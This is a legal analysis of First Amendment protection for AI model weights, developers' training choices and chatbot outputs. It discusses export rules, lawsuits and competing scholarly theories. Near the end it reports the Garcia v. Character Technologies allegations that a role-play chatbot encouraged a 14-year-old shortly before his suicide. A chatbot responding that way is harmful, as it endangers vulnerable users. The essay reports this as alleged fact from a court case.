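The federal government has mostly dealt with model weights through export law. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of advanced closed models, Reason reported. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted models with published weights and closed models less capable than the best open one. The department said the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being.

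These exemptions avoided most of the First Amendment problem. The rule did not restrict publication. It governed a developer's private transfer of a secret file to a foreign recipient, which looks like trade in a product. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the export regulations' general exception for published software as codifying First Amendment values. The Trump administration rescinded the January rule in May 2025, before anyone had tested it in court.

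The department restricted models again on 12 June 2026, when it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably screen users by nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Anthropic received limited permission to release Mythos 5 after about two weeks.

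The legal objections to that letter begin with the export statute. A user who sends a prompt gets an answer but never sees the weights, so it is a stretch to say that Anthropic has released its technology to that user. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner object code inside the United States is not an export, and Harvard Law Review argues by analogy from that exclusion. It adds that handing over the weights probably would be a release. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the models are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some sanctions powers. A court could decide such a case on the statute without reaching the First Amendment.

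Within weeks, a dispute began over foreign weights. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which set off a fight over who may build and distribute such systems (Stout, 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), relaying reporting by Axios, reported that officials were considering procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings instead of a ban. It added that the Commerce Department had examined putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would effectively block Americans from their technology without a licence. The department had not done so by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

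Each option would raise a different speech question. The government has wide freedom to choose what software its own agencies buy. An Entity List rule that stopped Americans from downloading Kimi K3 would test the argument that they have a right to receive the weights, because a Chinese company operating abroad has no First Amendment rights but its American users do. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask for foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it.

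The government would cite the TikTok decision in reply, but the concern about data collection that persuaded the justices in that case applies poorly to open weights. Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own computer doesn't have to send any data to China. The government would need evidence of some other danger, such as hidden flaws in the model or its usefulness to hackers.

### Four release rules under intermediate and strict scrutiny

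If a court finds that the First Amendment covers some releases of weights, it would then have to choose a level of scrutiny, and the choice would depend largely on how the law defines danger. A rule about models that can break into computer networks by themselves concerns what the weights do, and would probably get intermediate scrutiny. A rule about models that explain how to make a pathogen is closer to a rule about content. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court treated a ban on teaching specialised skills to terrorist groups as content-based, because whether the speakers broke the law depended on what they said.

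The government must also show that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it, as Martin required in *Junger*. CDT argued in 2024 that many proposed rules addressed speculative risks, but the evidence of risk has grown since then. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel 2025) reports that between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their models' biological expertise frequently exceeded that of human experts. These disclosures would help the government's case, though a model's expertise in a test does not prove that an amateur could build a weapon with its help.

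The open-weights letter concedes that nobody can recall weights after release, and adds that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. This irreversibility is the government's best reason for acting before publication, as it was in the gun-file case. But it also weakens the government's case, because a restriction achieves little if equally capable weights are already in circulation. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes controls that depend on whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do from controls that apply whenever a dangerous capability is present. The second kind is easier to administer but would be harder to defend in court.

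#### A ban on release above a capability level

A law might forbid publishing the weights of any model that scores above a set level on tests of its ability to help make biological weapons. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to show that models above that level give malicious users substantial new help, and that publishing the weights is more dangerous than offering the same model online. It has good evidence for the second claim, because users can strip the safeguards from some open models in minutes (MacCarthy 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). The ban would also leave hosted access lawful, which helps show that it does not burden much more speech than necessary. A ban based only on training compute would be harder to defend, since CDT doubts that compute clearly tracks any specific risk.

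Challengers would say that a ban is futile once a foreign laboratory publishes comparable weights. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on the servers of large cloud companies, which American law can reach. A determined attacker could still find a copy, but under intermediate scrutiny the government need not eliminate the danger entirely.

Under strict scrutiny the ban would probably fail, because challengers could name several less restrictive measures. The government could tighten controls on laboratories that supply DNA, or give vetted researchers access to the weights. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* compares AI policy to road safety, where separate rules bind car makers, drivers and bars, and treats blocking a release as a step to take rarely. Punishing the developer afterwards is inadequate because weights cannot be recalled,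 but that does not show that these other measures are inadequate too. The justices' deference in *Holder* might help the government, but the law in that case covered speech coordinated with listed terrorist groups and did not restrict independent advocacy.

#### A staged release

A staged-release rule would require a developer to offer its model first through a hosted service, or to selected researchers, and allow it to publish the weights after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days. A developer can switch off a hosted service if something goes wrong but cannot recall published copies of the weights, which supports both the rule itself and its timing.

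Intermediate scrutiny would require the government to show evidence that the early stage reveals problems that laboratory tests miss and lasts no longer than necessary. The first point might be especially hard to prove for open models. People using a hosted service use the model with its safeguards on, so 90 days of ordinary use reveal little about what people will do after removing them. Letting researchers test a version without safeguards would answer this objection.

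The rule would be more likely than a ban to survive strict scrutiny, because the developer could eventually publish. The government would still have to justify the length of the delay and choose the researchers by neutral criteria. If officials could extend the delay whenever they liked, judges would treat the rule as a ban or a licensing requirement.

#### An export licence

Requiring a licence to send secret weights to a foreign buyer raises few speech problems, as the 2025 rule showed. Requiring one to publish weights raises more, because a ban on unlicensed export then becomes a ban on unlicensed publication at home, as the courts found in *Bernstein* and *Junger*.

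To satisfy intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to show that foreign adversaries would gain something they could not get from Chinese open models. It would also have to explain what had changed since January 2025, when the Commerce Department judged that open release did more good than harm. The government could argue that published weights cannot be recalled, so a single foreign download defeats the control. That is true, but it means the rule must also restrict American readers, which increases the burden on speech that the government has to justify. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

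Strict scrutiny would be even harder to satisfy, since a challenger could propose less restrictive alternatives, such as controls on chip sales or on specific foreign customers. A challenger could also object that requiring a licence to publish is a prior restraint. Vagle recommends that any licensing scheme for weights include First Amendment safeguards, even though nobody knows whether weights are speech. This is sensible advice for drafters, because adding safeguards is a small burden compared with losing the whole scheme.

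#### A duty to test before release

A duty to test is the easiest of these rules to defend, because the developer may publish once it has done the tests. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to defend both the tests and their timing. For open weights, useful tests have to cover the model with its safeguards removed, since an attacker would run that version. Hoefer notes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already examines models in this way. The center lacks a published standard that connects findings to consequences.

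The argument that released weights cannot be recalled could be weaker if the law requires only a test, because a developer with alarming results may publish anyway. The government would then have to show that results change what developers do, perhaps because a company that knew of a danger would fear lawsuits. Barring release after a failed test would fix this problem, but the government would have to defend the law as it would a ban.

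Under strict scrutiny, the fate of a testing requirement would depend on its cost to developers and on what it tests for. A challenger could argue that the government should do the testing itself, or exempt small developers and people who make minor changes to an existing model. CDT also advises regulators to assess what a model does and avoid judging what it may express. A test of a model's skill at breaking into computer networks fits that advice, but a test for "election disinformation" does not, because a developer could pass or fail depending on which political claims the examiners considered false.

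## Whether designing and training a model is expression

Rules on release apply to a finished model, but other rules affect earlier decisions, such as which data a developer trains on, which answers it rewards and which requests the model should refuse. AI companies argue that a developer making these decisions resembles an editor, so a law that dictates the decisions changes what the company says. This argument does not depend on weights being speech, and a company that never publishes its weights can make it. Its main legal support is *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision about social media. xAI made the argument at length in a 2026 suit against Colorado, but no court ruled on it there.

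### The developer as editor

According to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), developers make value judgments at every stage of building a model. They choose the texts it learns from. They then train it further on sample questions with ideal answers, which requires deciding what an ideal answer is. For example, if a user asks whether the Supreme Court decided *Marbury v. Madison* correctly, the ideal answer might cite every relevant source or only the main ones. Developers also write guidelines for the people who rank the model's answers, and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every query. Finally, they can add filters that block some answers, such as directions for making a bomb.

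The company illustrates the point with basketball. A model might name Nikola Jokić of the Denver Nuggets as the best player because its training texts link him with the sport most often. A developer in Oklahoma City who dislikes the Nuggets could add data favouring Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, who plays for the local team, until the model named him instead.

This example shows that developers can deliberately put an opinion into a model. But xAI makes the much broader claim that "every choice" it makes in developing its chatbot, Grok, is an expressive act. Developers also choose which chips to buy and how many layers a network should have, and few people would call those choices messages. xAI also cites a blogger who told four chatbots that he needed fuel for his car and that the station was 100 feet away, and asked whether to walk or drive. Only Grok told him to drive. xAI infers that its competitors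 have an environmental bias, but they more likely made a simple reasoning mistake. That counts against xAI's claim, because an unintended mistake is not an editorial position.

xAI also describes Grok both as a disinterested search for truth and as the product of a "viewpoint-driven philosophy". The two descriptions are compatible, since a newspaper that aims at neutrality still exercises editorial judgment. A company that wants First Amendment protection for its design choices should therefore be able to point to the policy behind them. xAI does this best when it cites Grok's system prompt, which tells the model not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it can support them well.

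### What the Supreme Court said about curated feeds

The Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large social media platforms moderate posts. Texas barred the platforms from removing, demoting or labelling a post because of its viewpoint. The justices sent both cases back to the lower courts, but Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, discussed how the First Amendment applies to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. She did so to keep the Fifth Circuit from repeating its mistake of holding that choosing what appears in a feed is "not speech".

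Kagan relied on cases about older media. The Court had refused to let Florida make a newspaper print political candidates' replies to its criticism, or to let Massachusetts make the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade admit a group whose message they rejected. She concluded that choosing and arranging other people's speech is itself expression, even when the compiler leaves out very little. Texas wanted to correct the mix of viewpoints on the platforms, but she held that a state may not do so by overriding private editorial choices. On that reasoning, the Texas law would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny as applied to the main feeds.

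The opinion also limits who can use the argument. A law that makes someone carry other people's speech raises a First Amendment problem "if, though only if" that person is engaged in expression and the law would alter or disrupt it. A shopping mall that had to admit people handing out leaflets lost because its owner was not expressing anything. Law schools that had to admit military recruiters lost because hosting job interviews is not speech. Kagan added that an organisation may be expressive in one function and not in another, so the law schools' case would have looked different if the rule had covered their classes. Editorial choices can still be regulated. Cable operators exercise editorial discretion when they choose channels, but they had to carry local stations after the government showed that the rule was necessary to preserve local broadcasting.

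A developer's written rules on what a model should refuse to say are fairly close to Facebook's Community Standards. Choosing training data is less like the editing in these cases, because newspaper readers see the articles the editor selected, while a chatbot's users see new text and never the training texts. A developer would have to show that its choice of data shapes a message that reaches users. Whether the new text is speech is a separate question.

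Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Kagan's opinion but wrote separately to raise doubts about AI. She accepted that people exercise protected judgment when they decide what to exclude and write an algorithm to find it, even if the algorithm does most of the deleting. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, lists the kinds of curation she thought might get less protection, including algorithms that show users whatever they will probably like and decisions that foreign companies make on the orders of foreign executives. It also quotes her example of owners who "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask it to remove "hateful" content. She asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a language model works out what counts as hateful. The Nation (2024) praised her for leaving such questions open.

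Barrett's questions matter because the majority needed her vote on the feeds. Six justices joined Kagan's general principles, but only five, including Barrett, joined the part that applied them to the feeds. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, an analysis by the privacy group EPIC, suggests that either Barrett or Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson could be the swing vote, but Jackson did not join the part about the feeds. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three justices, regarded everything Kagan said about the feeds as non-binding.

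The majority did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* says it is unclear what happens when one algorithm both follows users' preferences and enforces a platform's rules. Chatbots raise the same difficulty, because their answers depend on both the user's request and the developer's policies.

Barrett's distinction suggests that a company makes its own choice when it writes a rule against endorsing political candidates and trains the model until it follows the rule. The company would delegate much of the choice if it had a second model score answers for "fairness" without defining the term. If a behaviour emerges that nobody at the company intended or knew about, a court following Barrett would have no human choice to protect.

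### xAI's suit against Colorado

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed with stated reservations in May 2024, covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in, important decisions about Colorado residents in areas such as hiring, lending, housing, insurance and health care. Developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which the law defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, age or disability. They had to give their business customers documents about these risks, publish a summary of how they managed them, and tell the attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had probably discriminated. Each violation could cost $20,000. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination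 Law* notes that businesses using such systems had further duties, including annual impact assessments.

The law exempted systems whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. That exemption became central to xAI's case. The company sued on 9 April 2026, before the law was due to take effect on 30 June, and made six claims:

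1. The anti-discrimination duty violates the First Amendment by changing what Grok says, limiting what users can receive from it, and favouring one viewpoint.
2. The disclosure duties are compelled speech.
3. The law regulates business that takes place entirely outside Colorado.
4. Its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.
5. Its key terms are unconstitutionally vague.
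6. Its exemption for diversity violates the Equal Protection Clause, which restricts laws that treat people differently by race.

Only the first claim depends on the comparison between developers and editors. xAI says it could comply only by changing its training data, its model's architecture or its fine-tuning, and that Colorado would thereby alter its message. It compares itself to the parade organisers and to the website designer in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), whom Colorado could not compel to create wedding websites for same-sex couples.

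The case paused before Colorado had to answer these arguments, but the state had good replies. It could have said that the law targeted discriminatory decisions, which are conduct. In the law schools case, the Supreme Court observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring may force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without becoming a regulation of speech. Colorado could also have disputed that xAI had to retrain Grok. The duty covered the risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses", and xAI's consumer terms already forbid people to use Grok for automated decisions about jobs, credit or housing, though its terms for business customers do not. If xAI had added that ban to its business terms, it would have lost some customers but probably removed much of the duty without changing any of Grok's answers.

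xAI's reply would be that Grok is one general-purpose system, so retraining it to rank job applicants differently could change how it answers unrelated questions. The exemption is also a real problem for the state. Colorado could argue that it depended on what a system did to a pool of applicants and not on any opinion. But the Supreme Court had just rejected a Colorado counselling law in *Chiles* because the state favoured one side of a controversy, and a judge might see the same fault here.

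On 24 April the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, it relied on a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that lets the federal government join equal protection cases of general public importance. The department argued that the law pushed businesses to adjust their AI systems by demographic group whenever results differed between groups. President Trump had criticised the law by name in a December 2025 executive order, which also created a task force to sue states over AI laws. Bloomberg Government called the intervention the administration's first move in court against a state AI law. The intervention drew attention to the case but did not support the theory that training a model is speech.

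Three days later, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the parties' joint request for a pause. He cited litigation costs and judicial efficiency, and did not address who would win. His order bars the attorney general from enforcing the law, or any replacement passed in the same legislative session, for violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules.

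The legislature replaced the law, and Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes a framework of transparency, documentation and consumer rights for automated tools that materially influence important decisions. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that businesses must tell people that they use such a tool and, after an unfavourable decision, explain what part it played. Under these duties, a developer has much less reason to say that the state is redesigning its model, but could still object to compelled disclosure.

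The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its rules were still a draft in late October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the final rules would not appear until shortly before the law took effect. By mid-November xAI had not filed its request for an injunction, and the only new docket entry since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal. So no judge has ruled on xAI's speech claim against either version of the law.

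### Safety duties compared with rules on bias

Colorado's old law concerned discriminatory decisions, whereas many AI safety proposals concern accidents or catastrophic misuse. Under *Moody*, a developer challenging a safety duty would have to identify what it is trying to express and explain how the duty changes that expression. Having to redesign a product is not enough, because then a rule against chatbots leaking users' passwords would raise the same constitutional problem as a rule about the political views chatbots express.

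A state cap on the computation used to train a model would make some models less capable, but it would leave developers free to choose their data, goals and refusal rules. It would apply equally to a model that predicts protein shapes. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookshop where prostitution took place, because the closure law had nothing to do with books. A developer might respond by citing *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which treated limits on campaign spending as limits on speech because reaching voters costs money. That comparison would be stronger if the cap covered only language models, since the state would then be limiting a resource people need to make one kind of expressive product. Even then, the cap would probably be content-neutral and face only intermediate scrutiny.

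A security standard is easier to defend. A rule that requires developers to protect their weights from theft doesn't change a model's answers, so the comparison with an editor doesn't help a developer that wants to keep its weights secret. A developer that wants to publish its weights could object, but its objection would concern release rather than design or training.

A developer that only has to test its model for dangerous capabilities can comply whatever the model produces. If the developer must also retrain any model that fails, the law starts to dictate content. A state that required companies to train their models to refuse requests for pathogen recipes would have to defend the requirement as a limit on what models may produce. But a developer could not easily claim to be acting as an editor, because it would have to argue that providing such recipes was part of its message.

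Developers would have their strongest case against a rule on political bias. If a state required chatbots to give balanced answers about abortion, officials would have to judge opinions, and a company with a different idea of balance would have to change what its model says. The state would also be pursuing ideological balance, an aim that *Moody* ruled out. Colorado's duty was less vulnerable than such a rule because it depended on how decisions affected people, but more vulnerable than a security standard because a developer might have had to change how its model described or ranked people.

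### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Developers can also use speech claims against a government that wants fewer safety limits. In early 2026 Anthropic wanted assurances that the Defense Department would not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The government said national security prevented it from accepting any restrictions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

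On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and issued a directive cutting it off from commercial dealings connected with the military. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction. She held that Anthropic would probably win on three grounds, listed in Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic* as retaliation for speech, denial of due process, and breach of the statutes that govern agencies.

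Lin protected Anthropic's public criticism of the government, so she did not need to decide whether Claude's limits, or the training behind them, were expression. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* reproduces parts of her opinion. She relied on the department's own records, which gave the company's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation. She wrote that punishing a company for such criticism is "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

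Her reasoning also leaves the government free to buy from someone else. She pointed out that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Developers can therefore cite the ruling against sanctions that punish them for their views, but it does not require any agency to accept their terms.

The comparison with an editor would matter if Congress ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its limits. Anthropic could then argue that the government was making it create something it objected to, which is a different claim from one of religious conscience. The claim would be stronger for a refusal to write propaganda than for a refusal to steer a drone, because steering a drone conveys no message.

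Lin's order was preliminary, and she delayed it for seven days so that the government could appeal. It also may not have covered a second supply chain designation, which the government had made under a different procurement statute. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Breaking Defense that some lawyers thought only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., could pause that designation.

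### Right-to-compute laws

Montana law subjects restrictions on computing to a test close to strict scrutiny, and a challenger does not have to prove that the computing is speech. Under the state's Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, government may restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes only if the restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The act defines computing resources to include software and machine learning as well as hardware.

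A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most to a cap on training compute under the First Amendment. Under the Montana act, however, a state agency that imposed the same cap would have to show that no less restrictive measure would work. Challengers could propose that developers run tests or improve security instead, and they would need to persuade the judge of only one workable alternative.

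The act allows some AI regulation. It counts some interests as compelling, including protecting people from harmful deepfakes and from fraud. It also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, to adopt a risk management policy.

Because Montana's act is an ordinary statute, it mainly constrains agencies and local governments. The state legislature could amend it or override it with a later AI law, and it does not bind Congress or other states. A constitutional amendment would be harder to undo, and New Hampshire legislators proposed one in 2025. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, has adopted a model version of the Montana act, and Ohio legislators introduced a similar bill in 2025.

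## Whether a model's output is speech, and whose

A company may make expressive choices in training a model without being the speaker of everything the model produces. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how factories make household bleach. The chatbot replies that they pass chlorine gas through caustic soda solution and explains the reaction. Nobody at the company wrote the answer or read it before the user did, and the user asked because they didn't know. If a state penalised chatbots for explaining what chlorine does, someone would have to claim a First Amendment right to that answer. The developer could claim to be speaking through the model. The user could claim to be speaking with the model as a tool, or to be a listener with a right to receive its output.

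A model has no free speech claim of its own under current law. The law professor Peter Salib, who argues in the *Washington University Law Review* that model outputs are not protected speech, discusses two scholars who thought advanced AI might one day qualify for rights. He replies that the Constitution gives rights to human beings within American jurisdiction. In 1983 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, remarked that a talking cat named Blackie had no speech rights.

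### The developer as speaker

If outputs are the developer's speech, the company can challenge a law in its own name, whether the law forbids certain answers or requires them. In a short 2023 essay, Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued that outputs are the developer's speech, at least in many common cases, but thought users' rights probably mattered more.

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, makes the fuller case. He starts from the Supreme Court's view in *Moody* that editorial choices are expression, and notes that this holds whether or not the material comes from other people. Like xAI in its Colorado suit, he counts a developer's training decisions as editorial choices, and he argues that the model's outputs reflect them. His best example is from early 2024, when Google's Gemini generated pictures of Asian Vikings and Black Nazis, the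 public blamed Google, and Google changed the system. The example supports Barthold because people objected to what the pictures conveyed. Blame alone would not make the pictures speech, since people also blame carmakers for bad brakes.

Salib argues that protected speech must communicate something from a person who has First Amendment rights, and that developers do not communicate through particular outputs because they neither intend the words nor know what they will be. GPT-4, for example, can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, though probably nobody at OpenAI has anything to say about it. Salib contrasts these outputs with *Papers, Please*, a video game about a border guard in a totalitarian state. Its designer might leave some scenes partly to chance, but only sparingly, so that the game as a whole still conveyed a view of such regimes.

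Training a model to have certain values does not change Salib's conclusion. A mother who teaches her child to be kind is not speaking when the child says she loves Aunt Jennifer, whom the mother dislikes. A company's ownership of the model does not change the conclusion either. Salib reads the Supreme Court's cases as deriving a corporation's speech rights from those of the people who make it up, so if no employee could claim the answer about bleach as their own speech, the company couldn't either.

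Barthold would reply that speakers have never had to know or endorse everything they present. The organisers of the St Patrick's Day parade in the case that *Moody* relied on let in nearly everyone without vetting their messages. Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land, and no librarian knows every opinion on the shelves. Barthold thinks a human choice anywhere in the process is enough, provided the end product is expressive.

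That reply shows that Salib's first premise cannot mean that a speaker must foresee every word. But the marchers and the people who wrote the library books had something to say, while no person composed the answer about bleach. Barthold's cases on editing do not settle what happens when the material has no human author.

Salib wrote before the Court decided *Moody*, and his second premise has weakened since. He described training methods as imparting values or style at a very general level. Developers now publish long documents about how their models should behave, such as the constitution Anthropic released for Claude in January 2026, and train the models to follow them. A company whose written policy is to explain ordinary chemistry but refuse to help with weapons can say that it chose to answer the question about bleach. Its claim to have chosen the sentence about caustic soda is much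 weaker. A court that asks, as Justice Barrett did in *Moody*, whether a human being made the expressive choice could accept the first claim and reject the second.

### The user as speaker

According to Salib, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats AI as the user's tool. On this view, if the government forbids an output that someone has asked for, it is regulating that person, regardless of what produced the text.

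Treating a model's output as the user's speech works well when the user supplies the content. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a letter to a newspaper is still the letter's author. Salib accepts that AI can be a tool for speech, like a loudspeaker, and would apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that burden that use. He extends the point to a performance artist who spends a month speaking only the words that a model feeds into an earpiece.

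The theory fails for the question about bleach, because the user was trying to learn something. Salib imagines Amber asking her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo. If Betty gets the recipe wrong in the poem, the mistake is hers. Likewise, a user who receives the wrong name for a chemical has not made an error about chemistry.

The user can still adopt the answer. If they copy the explanation into a leaflet for a school science fair, the leaflet is their speech, and a law against it would be an ordinary restriction on speech. Salib argues that safety laws would leave this freedom alone because they would limit what a model may generate, not what people may do with it. He compares such laws to punishing a leak, which deprives a newspaper of a story without censoring the newspaper. That is fair, but a user can't adopt an answer that the model never gave, so their complaint would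 be that of a listener who lost the chance to receive it.

### The user as listener

The listener theory does not require a human speaker, so it avoids most of Salib's objections to the other two. Barthold calls it the strongest argument for protection. The Supreme Court has repeatedly recognised a right to receive information, including in *Lamont*, where it struck down the rule on foreign communist propaganda. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), it protected a man who kept obscene films at home, though it relied partly on his right to privacy.

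Barthold uses *Smith v. California* (1959) to answer a possible government argument that listeners are entitled only to whatever remains after it has regulated the source. In that case, Los Angeles had punished a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without having to show that he knew its contents. The Court reasoned that such a rule would make booksellers stock fewer books, so the public would lose access to lawful ones. A developer facing penalties for harmful chemistry answers might likewise block legitimate ones.

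Salib agrees that listeners have rights but thinks they are weak when the speaker has none. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the government refused a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. The academics sued as listeners, and the Court required little more than a legitimate, good-faith reason for the refusal. Two years later, in *Pell v. Procunier*, the Court upheld a California rule against face-to-face press interviews with particular prisoners. Sunstein considers *Mandel* a special case because it concerned immigration. Salib responds with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another immigration case, which the government lost because the speaker was already in the United States and had rights of his own.

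*Bridges* shows that a speaker's status can matter, but it doesn't show that the lenient test applies outside immigration. *Lamont* is a problem for Salib because the American recipient won even though the foreign publishers had no First Amendment rights. The restrictions in *Mandel* and *Pell* limited access to a person and didn't stop anyone from reading a text. A ban on explaining how factories make bleach would withhold the information itself, which is closer to *Lamont*. But Barthold is too quick to call *Mandel* "a wash" and leave it out of his survey, because it is the closest the Court has come to saying what protection listeners have when nobody else in the case has a right to speak.

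The listener theory therefore gives the best argument that the First Amendment covers the answer about bleach, but it leaves the level of protection uncertain. It also has limits that the other theories do not. A false answer does little for a listener who wants the truth, and some outputs have no listener. If an AI agent ran the bleach factory and sent commands to its valves, nobody would receive ideas from those commands, even though they concerned the same chemical process.

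### Why Salib thinks safety laws must reach outputs

Salib also argues that regulators have to attach consequences to what models produce. Nobody understands how models work internally well enough to write a legal standard for safe weights, and no rule about training data can guarantee a safe result. He adds that regulators need a margin for error, because users can trick models into ignoring their safeguards. A model that readily explains how to make tear gas or rat poison might give more dangerous answers when tricked, so a law may need to penalise answers about tear gas and rat poison too.

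If outputs were fully protected speech, he argues, such a margin might fail strict scrutiny. Many penalties would also fail the test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which lets the government punish dangerous advocacy only if the speaker intended to produce imminent lawless action and was likely to do so, because a developer whose model misbehaves usually intended to prevent that.

The need for a law does not prove that what it restricts is unprotected, since governments need to deal with threats and libel too. Salib also accepts that a narrow ban on the most dangerous outputs might survive strict scrutiny. His argument is better read as a reason for judges to choose a lenient test where precedent allows it.

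The answer about bleach shows why the choice between the lenient tests matters. Chlorine is an ingredient of bleach and was also a weapon in the First World War, so a cautious legislature might restrict the answer as a safety margin. If a court followed *Mandel* and treated the answer as speech by an unprotected speaker, a sincere safety reason would probably be enough to uphold the law. If it treated the chatbot as a tool for speech, the law would have to be reasonably well tailored. Salib says that lawmakers applying that test should not ban chemistry in general and should concentrate on material help with especially dangerous compounds.

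Barthold worries about governments with other aims, and imagines a president who requires every chatbot to agree that the 2020 election was stolen. Salib's position would still require the government to have a genuine and legitimate reason. But the Court in *Mandel* upheld a law aimed at advocates of communism. A test that allowed that law would offer weak protection against political control of chatbots. This is a better objection to Salib's position than the dispute over whether developers intend the words.

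### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered some of these theories. The facts here come from the complaint, which a judge must accept as true when deciding a motion to dismiss. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app in which chatbots play characters, in April 2023. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one. He withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it a few days later and told the character that he could come home to her right away, and the chatbot's reply encouraged him. He died by suicide soon afterwards.

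His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders. Her claims included product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment barred every claim because the output was speech that users had a right to receive. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes the precedents behind the motion, in which courts dismissed suits blaming media companies for suicides and killings.

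The law professor Eric Goldman points out in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) that because Character AI relied on listeners' rights, it did not have to say whether it was the publisher of the output. It could therefore still deny being the publisher if somebody sued it for defamation. He thinks the company also gave up some of its strongest arguments with this choice.

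Garcia replied that output is not speech unless a human intends to convey a message. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports that her lawyers cited a case about a talking cat, and that the company called the citation "misplaced". TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a supporting brief that models generate text by statistical methods and without expressive purpose.

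Conway first held that the company could rely on its users' rights. Litigants normally cannot assert the rights of others, but courts often let sellers assert their customers' rights. In 1976, for example, the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge a law that barred sales to young men but not to young women. This part of the order lets developers use the listener theory even if they are not speakers themselves.

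She then asked whether the output was speech, since the users' rights were at stake only if it was. The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, and Conway wanted it to explain how they were alike. She noted that the Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as dialogue and plot. She accepted the company's point that courts use the test of intent for conduct such as burning a flag, but concluded that speech must be expressive too. Relying on Barrett's opinion, she thought the output looked more like a decision that a person had handed over to a machine. She was therefore "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage".

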